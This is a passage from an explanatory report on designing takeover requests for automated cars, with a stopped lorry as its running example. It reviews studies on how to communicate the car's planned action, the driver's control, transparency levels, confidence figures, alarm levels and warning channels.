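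Training people with failures is the hardest remedy to judge. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included practice with a failing aid beforehand, so trained operators might cope better than those results suggest. BEA recommended building surprise into pilots' simulator sessions, because the Air France crew had practised losing their airspeed readings only in a scenario they knew in advance. But experiencing failures is not enough by itself. The icing pilots received wrong information in about three approaches out of ten, and they still stalled in nearly nine out of ten of those approaches. Perhaps they also needed to learn how to recognise a wrong answer, for example by connecting a particular kind of shaking with the tailplane. Airlines can teach that in a simulator every six months. Most drivers will never have such a lesson, so a car's designers should assume that the first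 wrong suggestion a driver gets will come in a real emergency.

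## Showing what the system is doing and will do next

The car's intended action is the easiest of the four cues to get right. A car can misjudge whether the left lane is free, but it should nearly always be able to report correctly whether its own brakes are on. However, drivers can easily confuse this cue with a suggested manoeuvre. Someone who has just looked up from a book could mix up "Braking", which means the car is braking, and "Brake", which means the driver should brake.

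In the lorry case, a driver who takes "Brake" as a report will wait for the car to slow down, so nobody brakes for four seconds. The fallback manoeuvre then begins, and if it slows the car at 4 metres per second squared, the car stops about a metre short of the lorry. A damp road or a small error in the measured distance would be enough to cause a collision.

A driver who takes "Braking" as advice will press the pedal too, which may switch the automation off. Karakaya's dissertation, *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Technical University of Munich, 2024), lists the actions that end the car's control under UN Regulation 157, including holding the wheel while pressing the brake or the accelerator. Suppose the driver does this one second into the fallback manoeuvre, but brakes only half as hard as the car was braking. If the car's own braking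 stops at that point and the driver never presses harder, the car hits the lorry at about 67 km/h. Most drivers would press harder as the lorry got closer, but it would be safer if the car kept braking until the driver was braking at least as hard.

### Who has control

Under the same regulation, a driver can take control by holding the wheel, without steering or touching a pedal, if the car's sensors detect that the driver is paying attention. This is sensible for a routine handover, but in a hazard, a driver who grips the wheel and looks up to see what the car will do may have become responsible for braking without realising it. The car should therefore signal the moment when the driver takes control, and a light that shows who is driving may be too easy to miss.

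Drivers may not clearly understand the car's role to begin with. Karakaya cites research by Homans, Radlmayr and Bengler in which drivers distinguished only about three kinds of automation, grouping Level 2 with Level 3 and Level 4 with Level 5. A car that can stop itself when nobody responds may be at Level 3 or Level 4, so it could belong to either group.

Telling drivers about the fallback manoeuvre in advance may also make them less ready to act. Karakaya describes a simulator study by Ichinose and colleagues in which drivers had ten seconds to take over before roadworks. Three of the 14 drivers who believed the car could stop itself had a collision, compared with one of the 14 who had not heard about this function. Ichinose and colleagues think the first group was less prepared, mentally and physically. A difference of two drivers could easily be chance, but it is a reason to test how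 such messages affect people's driving as well as their understanding of the system.

### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested whether drivers benefit from hearing what the car is doing, why, or both. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. They steered and controlled the speed, but the car braked by itself if, for example, a pedestrian stepped into the road. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", a second heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

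Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard the reason. Hearing only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", made no difference compared with hearing no message. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was responsible for driving, so they paid less attention even to the steering, which was still their job. They also suggest that hearing the action without the reason left drivers wondering what was wrong.

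Both explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence for either. The messages significantly affected only one of six measures of safe driving, how often the students ran over the edge of the road. Koo and colleagues counted this over the whole drive, so the count doesn't show how people responded in the seconds after a message. There was also no handover, because the students were already driving.

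The results on attitude are less clear. Drivers rated the car higher on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability when they heard about the obstacle. Koo and colleagues report that the full message made people the most anxious, and conclude that drivers may dislike the safest message. However, they describe a mood scale on which higher scores are better, then report a higher score for the group they call the least positive. One of these must be a mistake, so the trade-off between safety and comfort is uncertain.

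*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) describes a 2021 study by Du and colleagues that came closer to a real handover. Takeover requests in a Level 3 car included the car's next action, the reason for the request, or both. People found the requests more useful and easier to use when they included the next action, with or without the reason. These results are opinions, but they don't suggest that drivers resent being told what the car will do next.

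### When the driver prefers a different manoeuvre

A driver who knows the car's plan may still disagree with it. Karakaya showed 49 people videos of an automated car that could not continue in its lane on a three-lane motorway. When the car was in the right-hand lane, only about 12% wanted it to stop in that lane. About 37% wanted it to stop on the hard shoulder, and the rest wanted it to move left.

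In a second experiment, 56 people sat in a moving simulator while the car drove itself in the right-hand lane and approached an obstacle. A tone and a voice announced that the car would stop, either in its lane or on the hard shoulder. The drivers did not have to do anything, and a short quiz beforehand had checked that they understood the messages. Even so, about 64% intervened in at least one of their two encounters, on average six seconds after the announcement began. Almost all of them pulled out to the left, and four collided with traffic coming up in that lane. In interviews, drivers mostly said they had wanted a different manoeuvre.

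For one group in this experiment, the pedals did not work during the manoeuvre and the steering wheel strongly resisted being turned. These drivers intervened about as often as the others. Some forced the wheel round and pulled into the next lane, where they could neither accelerate nor brake, and the group had more dangerous incidents in total. The driver and the car steering together probably did worse than either would have done alone. Karakaya concludes that a car that blocks the driver's controls must block all of them, including the steering.

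A third experiment tested whether a better display would help. Thirty-six people drove with two versions of a head-up display. Both versions drew the car's planned path on the road and marked the obstacle, and one also recommended what the driver should do if they took over. About 73% of people intervened at least once. The recommendation did not change how many did, but it changed what they did. When the middle lane was occupied, 70% of those who intervened without a recommendation still went left, compared with 21% of those who had one.

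People still intervened when the planned path was shown clearly, although the experiment can't show whether more would have done so without it. Suggesting a manoeuvre seems to have helped in a way that showing the intended action did not. A driver who has already decided to reject the car's plan gains little from seeing more of it, but may still accept advice on how to carry out their own. The recommendations were always correct, so the results don't show what effect a wrong one would have.

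Drivers can also reasonably object to the car's plan, because a car stopped in its lane on a real motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it. In the simulator, the software never failed, so anyone who left it alone stopped safely. In a fourth experiment, 35 people drove near an automated car as it carried out different manoeuvres. They coped best when it stopped on the hard shoulder, less well when it swerved left to imitate a driver intervening, and worst when it stopped in its own lane.

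The danger also continues after the car has stopped. Most of the drivers who let it stop then pulled out to the left from a standstill, into a motorway lane, instead of passing the obstacle on the hard shoulder. A display that goes blank when the fallback manoeuvre ends therefore leaves the driver without help while they are still in danger.

Karakaya turns these results into a procedure. If the lane to the left is free, the car announces its manoeuvre, shows its planned path, recommends an action and gives the driver five seconds to take over. After that it blocks the controls or, if it can't, asks the driver not to intervene. If the lane to the left is occupied, it blocks the controls from the start where it can. Blocking them in the lorry case would stop the driver from swerving into the other car, but also from correcting the system if it had misread the scene. Karakaya's participants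 were mostly young, traffic was light and the car was doing 80 km/h, so nobody has tested the procedure in a scene as urgent as the lorry case.

Giving the driver less time to object may also prevent the conflict. Karakaya cites a study by Feierle and colleagues in which no driver intervened when an automated car in a city began its manoeuvre 0.7 seconds after announcing it and then braked very hard.

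### Three levels of transparency

Drivers might accept the car's plan more readily if they could see the reasons for it. In 2014, Chen and colleagues set out a model of what an automated system should show a person who works with it. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) explains the model, which applies the three levels of Endsley's model of situation awareness to the system. The person should be able to perceive what the system is doing, understand why, and foresee what will come of it. Each level includes the information from the one before.

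| Level | What the system shows | What it adds in the lorry case | Time to say everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and plan | "Car will brake to a stop in this lane." | 3.6 seconds |
| 2 | Its reasons, including what limits its choices | "Lorry stopped. Left lane blocked." | 5.6 seconds |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, and how uncertain that is | "Car will stop just in time." | 8.0 seconds |

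If the car kept its speed, it would reach the lorry before a voice finished the Level 3 message. A display can show some of the same information at a glance, so the model still has some use for drivers. But it came from military research on robots and their operators, and most experiments on it gave people far more time.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it. The results varied with the task, the kind of system, and how well designers had fitted the extra information into existing displays.

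Van de Merwe and colleagues then tested transparency in ship navigation, using on-screen displays. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they need to avoid collisions, and developed the displays in workshops with five. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret what an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings was showing them. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes the experiment, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload. The dissertation concludes that people need to see the system's reasoning to supervise it safely. The navigators had to understand the system's plan, which is most of what an officer does when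 supervising such a system, but they did not have to take over from it.

Understanding a system's reasoning should also help people notice when it is wrong, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024, *Cognitive Research*), 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions. For every mission, a program recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The recommendation was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the program also showed which vehicle it rated better on speed, fuel use and risk of detection, and how it had calculated each score.

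With this extra information, students made better decisions overall, made correct ones faster and reported a lower workload. They improved by accepting good recommendations more often, but were no better at rejecting bad ones, even though the program's mistakes were visible in the chart. For example, if the program had ignored the effect of rain, the chart had no symbol for rain. Perhaps neatly charted calculations look convincing whether or not they are right. For a driver, this implies that showing the reason for an action can make a correct action easier to accept without making a wrong one much easier to spot.

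Avetisyan and colleagues applied the three levels to driving. They showed 340 people online videos of an automated car doing something unexpected, such as stopping abruptly in a city street. One group got no explanation. Others read, or read and heard, what the car had detected ("Running pedestrian detected"), how it interpreted this (the pedestrian intended to cross), or also what might happen next ("90% risk of hitting a pedestrian").

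All of the explanations improved people's answers to questions about the scene. The simplest did about as well as the longest, with no significant difference between the levels. People trusted the car most when it told them what it had detected and what this meant, but not its prediction. They also reported a higher workload with that explanation than with none. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people were working harder to understand the scene. Nobody had to take control or put down a book, and the videos lasted 30 to 45 seconds, so the extra effort had no consequences for them.

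### Why the results disagree

Other experiments found that transparency helped little, or only up to a point. Boyce and colleagues had 45 students monitor a simulated robot vehicle travelling with a squad of soldiers. One group saw the robot's current status, a second also saw its reasons, and a third saw its reasons and predictions. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload. Only the group that saw the reasons without the predictions came to trust the robot more.

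Part of the disagreement arises because each added level also puts more on the screen. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, compared five studies. Showing a system's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies, adding more information made it worse. In the only study that measured situation awareness, showing reasons and predictions improved it, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. A study that adds a useful fact and a cluttered chart at the same time measures their combined effect, so it can't show that the fact was useless.

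Researchers also define the same level differently. In Chen's model, Level 1 covers the system's own state, goal and plan. In Avetisyan's videos, Level 1 was an object on the road, which would count as a hazard cue in a handover. The *Cognitive Research* study compared Level 1 with all three levels together, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the predictions. Two experiments on "high transparency" may therefore have tested quite different displays.

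Whether transparency helps also depends on the kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on controlling an industrial plant. Transparency helped in the two where the automation controlled individual components, but not in the one where it carried out whole procedures and had separate displays. An automated car is more like the system that carries out procedures, since it steers, brakes and chooses a lane as part of one plan.

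These results may also not carry over to an emergency because operators may have less time. With 25 seconds and a single task, people can read a chart, compare it with the scene and change their minds. If they have too little time to read the display, its effect may depend mostly on how much it distracts them. The positive results on workload are the least likely to carry over, because a display that takes ten seconds to read adds little burden when people have 25.

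### From supervising to taking over in seconds

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to emergency conditions. Forty-eight drivers supervised a Level 2 car in a simulated city. The car failed six times to respond to a hazard and gave no warning, so drivers had about ten seconds from the first visible sign of trouble to the collision. One group had no added display, a second saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, a third saw the path it planned to take over the next three to five seconds, and a fourth saw both. When the car failed, a box was missing, the path ran into the hazard, or both.

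Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness higher than did drivers who saw either no display or both the boxes and the path. Drivers who saw the path, with or without the boxes, trusted the car more. Worryingly, they gave these ratings after events in which the path could lead straight into a pedestrian or a parked car, so showing a plan seems to make people trust a system even when the plan is bad.

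Drivers took over in time in about 85% of cases, and none of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising situation awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted in time, and those who had just avoided a crash may well have felt more aware. Each group also had only twelve people, too few to detect a modest effect on driving. These drivers were already watching the road, so they could follow the display as the problem developed, whereas a driver who is reading would first see it at the takeover request.

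The results from supervision therefore apply best to operators who are already supervising and have time to read. A ship's officer with several minutes to decide can use the reasons and the predicted outcome, and may well spot a conflict with something the system has missed. A remote pilot needs to see the intended action more than a driver does, because a driver can feel the car brake. A driver with eight seconds can take in only a few words, too few to cover every level of transparency. The predicted outcome is usually the one to leave out, since the driver will soon see it.

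The earlier example of an intended action, "Car will brake to a stop in this lane in 4 seconds", would not work in the lorry case. It takes almost five seconds to say, so the car would start braking before the message ended. It could also lead the driver to spend those seconds deciding whether to intervene, and Karakaya's results suggest that many would swerve left.

It would be better for the car to start braking as soon as it issues the request. If it braked firmly then, it would stop with more than 120 metres to spare. Braking also needs much weaker evidence than changing lanes, so a false alarm would be tolerable. The message could then be "Car braking. Left lane blocked." It has five words, like the best of the earlier messages, and "Car" makes it harder to mistake the report for an order. "Left lane blocked" gives a reason that a driver who dislikes the plan can check before swerving.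 If the car can't brake by itself, or its designers want it to wait, "Brake. Left lane blocked." is still the better message, because the driver then has to brake.

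## Telling the operator how sure the system is

The message "Left lane blocked" sounds equally certain whether the car has tracked a vehicle there for ten seconds or picked up one faint radar echo. Adding the detection confidence as a percentage would let the driver tell these cases apart. But the percentage takes time to absorb and adds no fact about the road, so it is worth including only if it changes how the driver responds to the rest of the message.

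### What a percentage can refer to

A system could attach a percentage to its whole record, to one detection or to one piece of advice.

| Figure | In the lorry case | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run accuracy | "This car's hazard reports are right 90% of the time." | Rarely, for example after a software update |
| Confidence in this detection | "Lorry in your lane: 80% certain." | With every object, and as the car gets closer |
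| Confidence in this advice | "Brake: 95% certain." | With the object, the traffic and the time left |

The last two can differ widely at the same moment. Suppose the sensor data imply an 80% chance that the object is a lorry, a 15% chance that it is some other solid obstacle and a 5% chance that it is harmless, such as the shadow of a bridge. The system's confidence that the object is a lorry is only 80%, but its confidence that the car should brake is 95%. Confidence in advice to change lane is usually lower than confidence in each fact behind it, because several things have to be true at once. If the system has 95% confidence that the left lane is clear, and 95% confidence that a clear lane would stay clear for long enough, its confidence that changing lane is safe can be only about 90%.

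A driver who hears "80% certain" during a takeover will probably think it means how sure the system is about what to do. If the figure refers to how sure the system is about what the object is, it makes good advice to brake sound doubtful.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Of every 1,000 objects it reports with 80% confidence, about 800 should be there. If only 600 are, the system is overconfident, and a driver who believes its figures will rely on it too much. A manufacturer can check this by grouping recorded detections by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. The recordings have to include the fog, roadworks and odd loads that lead to handovers, because a system can be well calibrated on clear motorways and badly overconfident elsewhere.

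To be useful, the confidence figure has to be well calibrated, and lower when the system is wrong than when it is right. A system that is right 90% of the time could attach "90% certain" to every report and be perfectly calibrated, but the driver would have no way to tell which reports were wrong.

Researchers also describe people's trust as calibrated. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) takes its definitions from Lee and See, who call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See also ask whether trust rises and falls as the automation's abilities change, and whether a person trusts some of its functions more than others. For example, a driver may be right to trust the car to detect lorries but not motorcycles. The two kinds of calibration are connected because a driver who carefully adjusts their trust to an overconfident display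 will end up trusting the car too much.

### Why most alarms from a good detector can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases without a hazard, and 1 case in 200 has a hazard. In 20,000 cases there will be 100 hazards, and the detector will catch 95 of them. It will also give false alarms in 1% of the other 19,900 cases, or 199 times. That makes 294 alarms, of which 95 are real, so an alarm is right about 32% of the time.

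A driver who has just heard an alarm needs to know how often alarms are right, which for this detector is 32% of the time. A manufacturer could truthfully report much higher figures, because the detector finds 95% of hazards and gives the right answer in 99% of all cases, mostly by correctly not sounding an alarm.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common hazards are. With a hazard in 1 case out of 20, the same detector's alarms would be right 83% of the time, and with 1 in 5, 96%. A single accuracy figure in the owner's manual therefore can't be right for both an empty motorway and a city street. For 90% of alarms to be right when only 1 case in 200 has a hazard, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900 without missing any more hazards.

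Experiments in the 1990s found that when fewer than half of alarms are right, people learn to respond to them more slowly and may ignore them completely. This is called the cry-wolf effect. If only one alarm in three is real, a driver who is reading a book could be slow to put it down for the real one.

### Alarms with more than one level

Dividing alarms by likelihood can limit the cry-wolf effect. Suppose the detector in the example gives a "likely" alarm only when the evidence is strong, and that this covers 70 of the hazards and 10 of the false alarms. A "likely" alarm is then right 88% of the time. The remaining 214 alarms become "possible" alarms, and only 12% of those are right. The operator now knows which alarms to respond to immediately, even though the detector is no more accurate.

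Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. People did a tracking task while judging whether four displayed numbers came from a signal. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. Automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and the graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their load.

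Later work suggests that more levels do not always help. *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers’ Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload* (Figalová, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Zirk and colleagues that compared three-level and four-level alarms with two ordinary alarms, a lenient one that sounded readily and a strict one that sounded only on strong evidence. People did best with the strict alarm. They did better with the four-level alarm than with the three-level or lenient ones, but they mostly treated its four levels as two, in effect turning it into the strict alarm.

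Ignoring "possible" alarms may be sensible, but in the worked example an operator who ignores all of them misses 25 of the 100 hazards, as well as the five that the detector never found. Zirk and colleagues recommend the strict alarm where a missed event is not a safety problem, and four levels where the system has to report even weak evidence. The system has to report even weak evidence of a stopped lorry, so four levels are the better fit there.

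### Confidence that changes as the situation does

A display can show confidence continuously instead of in levels, as the icing aid did in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). An overall reliability figure can't help a pilot decide whether to follow the aid in a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter's display showed the aid's current confidence and how it had recently changed. Pilots who had this display were more ready to reverse a response that wasn't working, perhaps because they could see confidence fall after they acted on the advice.

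A driver can't use such a display as easily as a pilot can. A pilot who lowers the nose can see whether the aircraft recovers and, if it doesn't, try the opposite, but a driver who has pulled out in front of another car can't undo the move.

Still, simulator experiments have found that drivers benefit too. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed some drivers a symbol of a confused face with open palms when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a longer time to collision, the time left before they would hit something at their current speed. They also seemed to understand better that the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more than drivers without the symbol did.

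In an experiment published the same year, Helldin and colleagues used seven bars, like the signal strength on a phone. Drivers who saw the bars took control sooner when they had to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. But they trusted the automation less, a result that *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts with that of the confused face. The two results are compatible, because a display that often shows low confidence should lower average trust, and one that rarely does may raise it. A display should be judged on whether trust is low when the automation is unreliable.

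Kunze and colleagues put 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car doing 70 mph on a two-lane motorway and had them search for shapes on a tablet while patches of fog came and went. The researchers recorded how often people looked up, how many searches they finished and how much they said they trusted the car. One group saw a picture of a heartbeat beside a number showing its rate, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. After 20 minutes, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing in the next lane.

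At the worst moment, drivers with the heartbeat display were 2.77 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.64 seconds for the others. They also swerved less sharply and answered more questions about the traffic correctly. Their takeover times were not significantly shorter (2.09 seconds compared with 2.36), although *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020) cites the study as evidence of faster takeovers. When fog closed in, the drivers with the display trusted the car less and put more of their attention on the road, while the others did neither.

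But this took effort. They spent about 12% of the time before the request looking at the display, finished fewer searches even in clear air, and complained about having to keep checking it. The heartbeat also followed the visibility exactly, so the experiment can't show what happens when a display is overconfident.

### Confidence or early warning?

The heartbeat had been at its highest for 40 seconds before the takeover request. Drivers who noticed it had 47 seconds to prepare for the stopped vehicle instead of seven, so they may have benefited more from the early notice than from knowing how sure the system was.

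The same doubt applies to Figalová and colleagues' own experiment. Forty-two drivers each received ten takeover requests while doing a search task in a Level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h. For one group, a strip of light around the windscreen showed the car's reliability in green, yellow, orange and red. These drivers took over more smoothly, and neither their own ratings nor recordings of their brain activity showed a higher workload. But before every request, the light turned yellow for three seconds, orange for three and red for one, which gave them seven seconds' extra notice.

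The light also gave false warnings. It turned yellow 24 times, and a takeover request followed ten of those times, or 42%. A request followed orange 63% of the time and red 83% of the time. Nobody told the drivers these figures, only that a request became more likely from one colour to the next, and that seems to have been enough.

In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025; Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze who tested the heartbeat) had 60 people go through simulated takeovers online, some with an alert about the system's uncertainty before the takeover request. With the alert, people felt better prepared, found the timing more appropriate and better understood the reason for the request. Switching from another task became only slightly easier. These are ratings from people at a computer, so they don't show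 that the alert would improve anyone's driving.

Early notice can also make drivers take over too soon. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review, describes a 2022 study by Shull and colleagues in which sounds and pictures about the car's current capability made people look at the display for longer and take over early. Taking over early is harmless on an empty road, but it takes away time that the car is meant to free for other activities, such as reading.

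In the lorry case, nothing would lower the car's confidence level before its sensors detected the lorry. A confidence display helps more with conditions that develop over many seconds, such as fog, heavy rain or fading lane lines, than with an object that appears suddenly.

### When confidence should change the decision

After the request, the driver has to consider both the system's accuracy and what is at stake. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, tried to measure how well people do this. They began with an online survey of 315 people in China about three decisions: whether to avoid a possible collision at a junction, whether to overtake a slow vehicle, and whether to take the shorter or longer route. For each decision, people rated every combination of the system's advice and the driver's choice from −10 to +10, assuming the system was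 always right.

The average ratings for the junction were as follows.

| | System advises avoiding | System advises not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver does not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Because people assumed that the system was right, the left-hand column can stand for a car really coming and the right-hand column for a clear junction. If the advice is right with probability *p*, a choice is worth

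*pv* + (1 − *p*)*w*

where *v* is its rating if the advice is right and *w* its rating if the advice is wrong. Zhang and colleagues add this up over all the choices a person makes and call the total the actual achieved gain. The optimal perceived gain is the highest total the person could have reached by always making the best choice. The difference between them measures how far someone's decisions fall short by the survey's own values.

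If the system advises the driver not to avoid, following the advice is worth 2.77*p* − 3.96(1 − *p*), and avoiding anyway is worth 0.25*p* + 5.57(1 − *p*). The table gives the results for the three accuracy levels in Zhang and colleagues' first simulator study.

| Accuracy of the advice | Not avoiding, as advised | Avoiding anyway | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.08 | 2.38 | Avoid |
| 90% | 2.10 | 0.78 | Don't avoid |
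| 99% | 2.70 | 0.30 | Don't avoid |

The two choices are equally good when this advice is about 79% accurate, which is the operator's break-even accuracy. For the opposite advice, to avoid, the break-even accuracy is only about 21%, because avoiding a car that isn't there does little harm. The calculation is similar to the one for the designer's threshold for showing advice, but here the driver has already received the advice and has to decide whether to obey it.

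So if the system's accuracy is between 21% and 79%, the driver should avoid the hazard regardless of what the system advises. Above 79%, they should follow the advice. Telling them that the accuracy is 99% instead of 90% doesn't change what they should do. Telling them that it is 60% instead of 90% changes it only when the system advises them not to avoid the hazard.

Designers should not use these exact thresholds in a car. The ends of the rating scale stood for extremes such as causing or saving a life, yet the average rating for failing to avoid a car was only −3.96, not much further from zero than the 2.77 for saving a little time. If failing to avoid a car were rated −100, the break-even accuracy would be about 98% for advice not to avoid and 2% for advice to avoid. The overtaking ratings are also odd. People rated overtaking against the system's advice at +0.55 and staying behind when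 it advised overtaking at −2.74, as if missing a chance to overtake were worse than a dangerous attempt. Some may have been rating obedience to the system more than the outcome.

### Deciding in a hurry

Zhang and colleagues then tested how people actually decide. In the first simulator study, 54 people watched a car drive itself on a monitor. A voice announced that the system was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate, and later described a situation and gave advice. The picture froze, and people pressed one of two keys. With no time limit, they took 3.5 seconds on average, and their decisions fell 15.4% short of the optimum. They followed the advice more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but always at a rate below the stated accuracy.

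In the second study, another 54 people had a time limit, and the announced accuracy was always 90%. Their decisions fell 24.4% short with 2.5 seconds to decide, 38.4% with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% with half a second. One participant described pressing whatever the voice had just named, because there was no time to think.

The effect of time pressure depended on the decision. At the junction, people followed the advice more often when they had half a second to decide than when they had longer, but when overtaking or choosing a route, hurried people more often made the cautious choice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a small shift towards following advice in a very different task, in which 28 people assessed pathology images with advice from an AI program. The weight they gave to its advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, where 1 would mean adopting it completely.

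The growing shortfall is hard to interpret. By the survey's ratings, following the advice is always the best choice at 90% accuracy, so people who followed it more often at the junction should have come closer to the optimum. They may not have done so because each suggestion was right in one trial and wrong in another, which made the advice right half of the time, whatever accuracy the voice announced. If the scores reflected the real outcomes, people lost points for believing the voice. The 15.4% is also an imperfect baseline, because it comes from different people and averages three levels of accuracy.

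Pressing a key is also much easier than taking over a car. The participants did not have to put down a book, check a mirror or steer, and the traffic stood still while they thought. Real drivers with 2.5 seconds to decide would presumably do worse and find a percentage even less useful.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve people's decisions by playing three short beeps in the kinds of trial where earlier participants had done badly. Eight people reached 79% of the optimum with these selective beeps, 41% with beeps in every trial and 29% with none. In a further pilot, four people reached 79% with a combination of sounds and pictures that varied with urgency, and 35% with no alert. With so few people, these results only justify a larger test. But they fit the idea that an extra signal works best if the operator gets it only when it could change their decision.

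### Number, word, colour or silence

A designer who does want to communicate confidence can choose between several formats.

| Format | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "80% certain" | Precise enough to compare with a break-even accuracy | Few drivers know the break-even accuracy or have time to compare |
| Word | "Probably a lorry" | Quick to understand | People attach very different probabilities to the same word |
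| Colour | Orange light around the windscreen | Visible while reading | Doesn't show what the system is unsure about |
| Silence below a threshold | No arrow | Takes no time | Drivers may take it to mean that all is well |

The evidence favours a few clear steps over a fine scale, though no experiment described here compared all four. Zirk's participants reduced four levels to two. After testing a strip of light that shaded gradually from red to green, Faltaous and colleagues recommended distinct colours and slow changes. Kunze and colleagues argue for several levels because their drivers adjusted to the density of the fog, but those drivers had many minutes to do so.

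Krüger and colleagues' test of a vibrating belt shows that withholding a warning until the system is certain can have drawbacks. *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), an earlier thesis on the same experiment, describes the set-up. Fourteen people manually drove a simulated car at 120 km/h in fog that limited their view to 33 metres, about one second ahead. The belt buzzed on the side from which another vehicle was approaching. In a tunnel, the car's sensors could detect that something was coming but not which lane it was in. One version of the belt then stayed silent until the sensors had identified the lane. Another swept the vibration back and forth across the possible directions.

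Drivers did better with the sweeping signal than with silence, and in poor visibility they accepted it about as well as a signal from sensors that had no uncertainty. They were already driving, so the experiment does not show that someone who is reading when a takeover begins could use the belt. But the signal had an advantage over a percentage such as "60% certain" because it showed drivers what to check, which was the lane of the car behind them.

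When confidence is low, a system can reasonably withhold a suggested manoeuvre but still report the hazard, with a signal that the report is uncertain. Following doubtful advice may lead a driver to steer into another car, but the driver can respond to a doubtful hazard report by looking for the hazard.

### What to teach beforehand

Long-run accuracy doesn't change during an emergency, so the driver should learn it before the trip, if at all. A count would probably help more than a percentage. "About one warning in three is a real hazard, so check the road every time" is more useful than "99% accurate", even when both are true of the same detector. Drivers also need to know which conditions make the system less reliable, and what each colour or symbol means.

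Everyone in the experiments got this preparation. Kunze's drivers practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres, and Figalová's drivers learned what each colour stood for. Faltaous and colleagues also recommend training. These studies did not include untrained drivers, so they can't show how well someone would understand the displays in a newly bought or hired car. Teaching is also not enough by itself, since McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did worse when they knew only the aid's overall reliability.

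The system should show how sure it is about the current situation in the minutes before a handover, when a driver can still respond by, say, putting down a book. A ship's officer may be able to use this information even after the alarm. If a collision-avoidance system is only 60% sure that a radar echo is a fishing boat, the officer has time to check with binoculars before changing course.

In the lorry case, "Lorry in your lane: 80% certain" takes almost three seconds to say and would not change what the driver should do, because braking would be right even at 60%. Confidence about whether the left lane is clear could matter, but the driver can judge that better from the mirror than from a percentage. If the sensors detect the other car, "Car braking. Left lane blocked." needs no figure. If they don't have a clear view of the lane, "Car braking. Left lane unknown." is just as short, and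 the driver knows where to look.

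## Choosing the wording, channel, order and timing

The warning "Car braking. Left lane blocked." can't help a driver who is looking at a book unless the driver notices it. A voice can say it in two seconds, but loud music may drown it out. The driver could read the same words faster on the dashboard, but may not look there. Channels also differ in the kind of information they carry and in what they interfere with.

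| Channel | What it can carry | How fast | What it interferes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | That the driver must act, and roughly how urgently | A fraction of a second | Other sounds; irritating if frequent |
| Speech | An action and a short reason | Two or three words a second | Conversation and phone calls; the driver can't replay it |
| Picture on the road view | Which lane or object matters | One glance, once the driver looks up | The view of the road behind it |
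| Dashboard text | Details that can wait | A few words per glance | Looking at the road and mirrors |
| Light | Who is driving, or one of a few levels of urgency | A fraction of a second, even from the corner of the eye | Very little, but it doesn't explain anything |
| Vibration | That the driver must act, and perhaps a side | A fraction of a second | Very little, but some people find it annoying |

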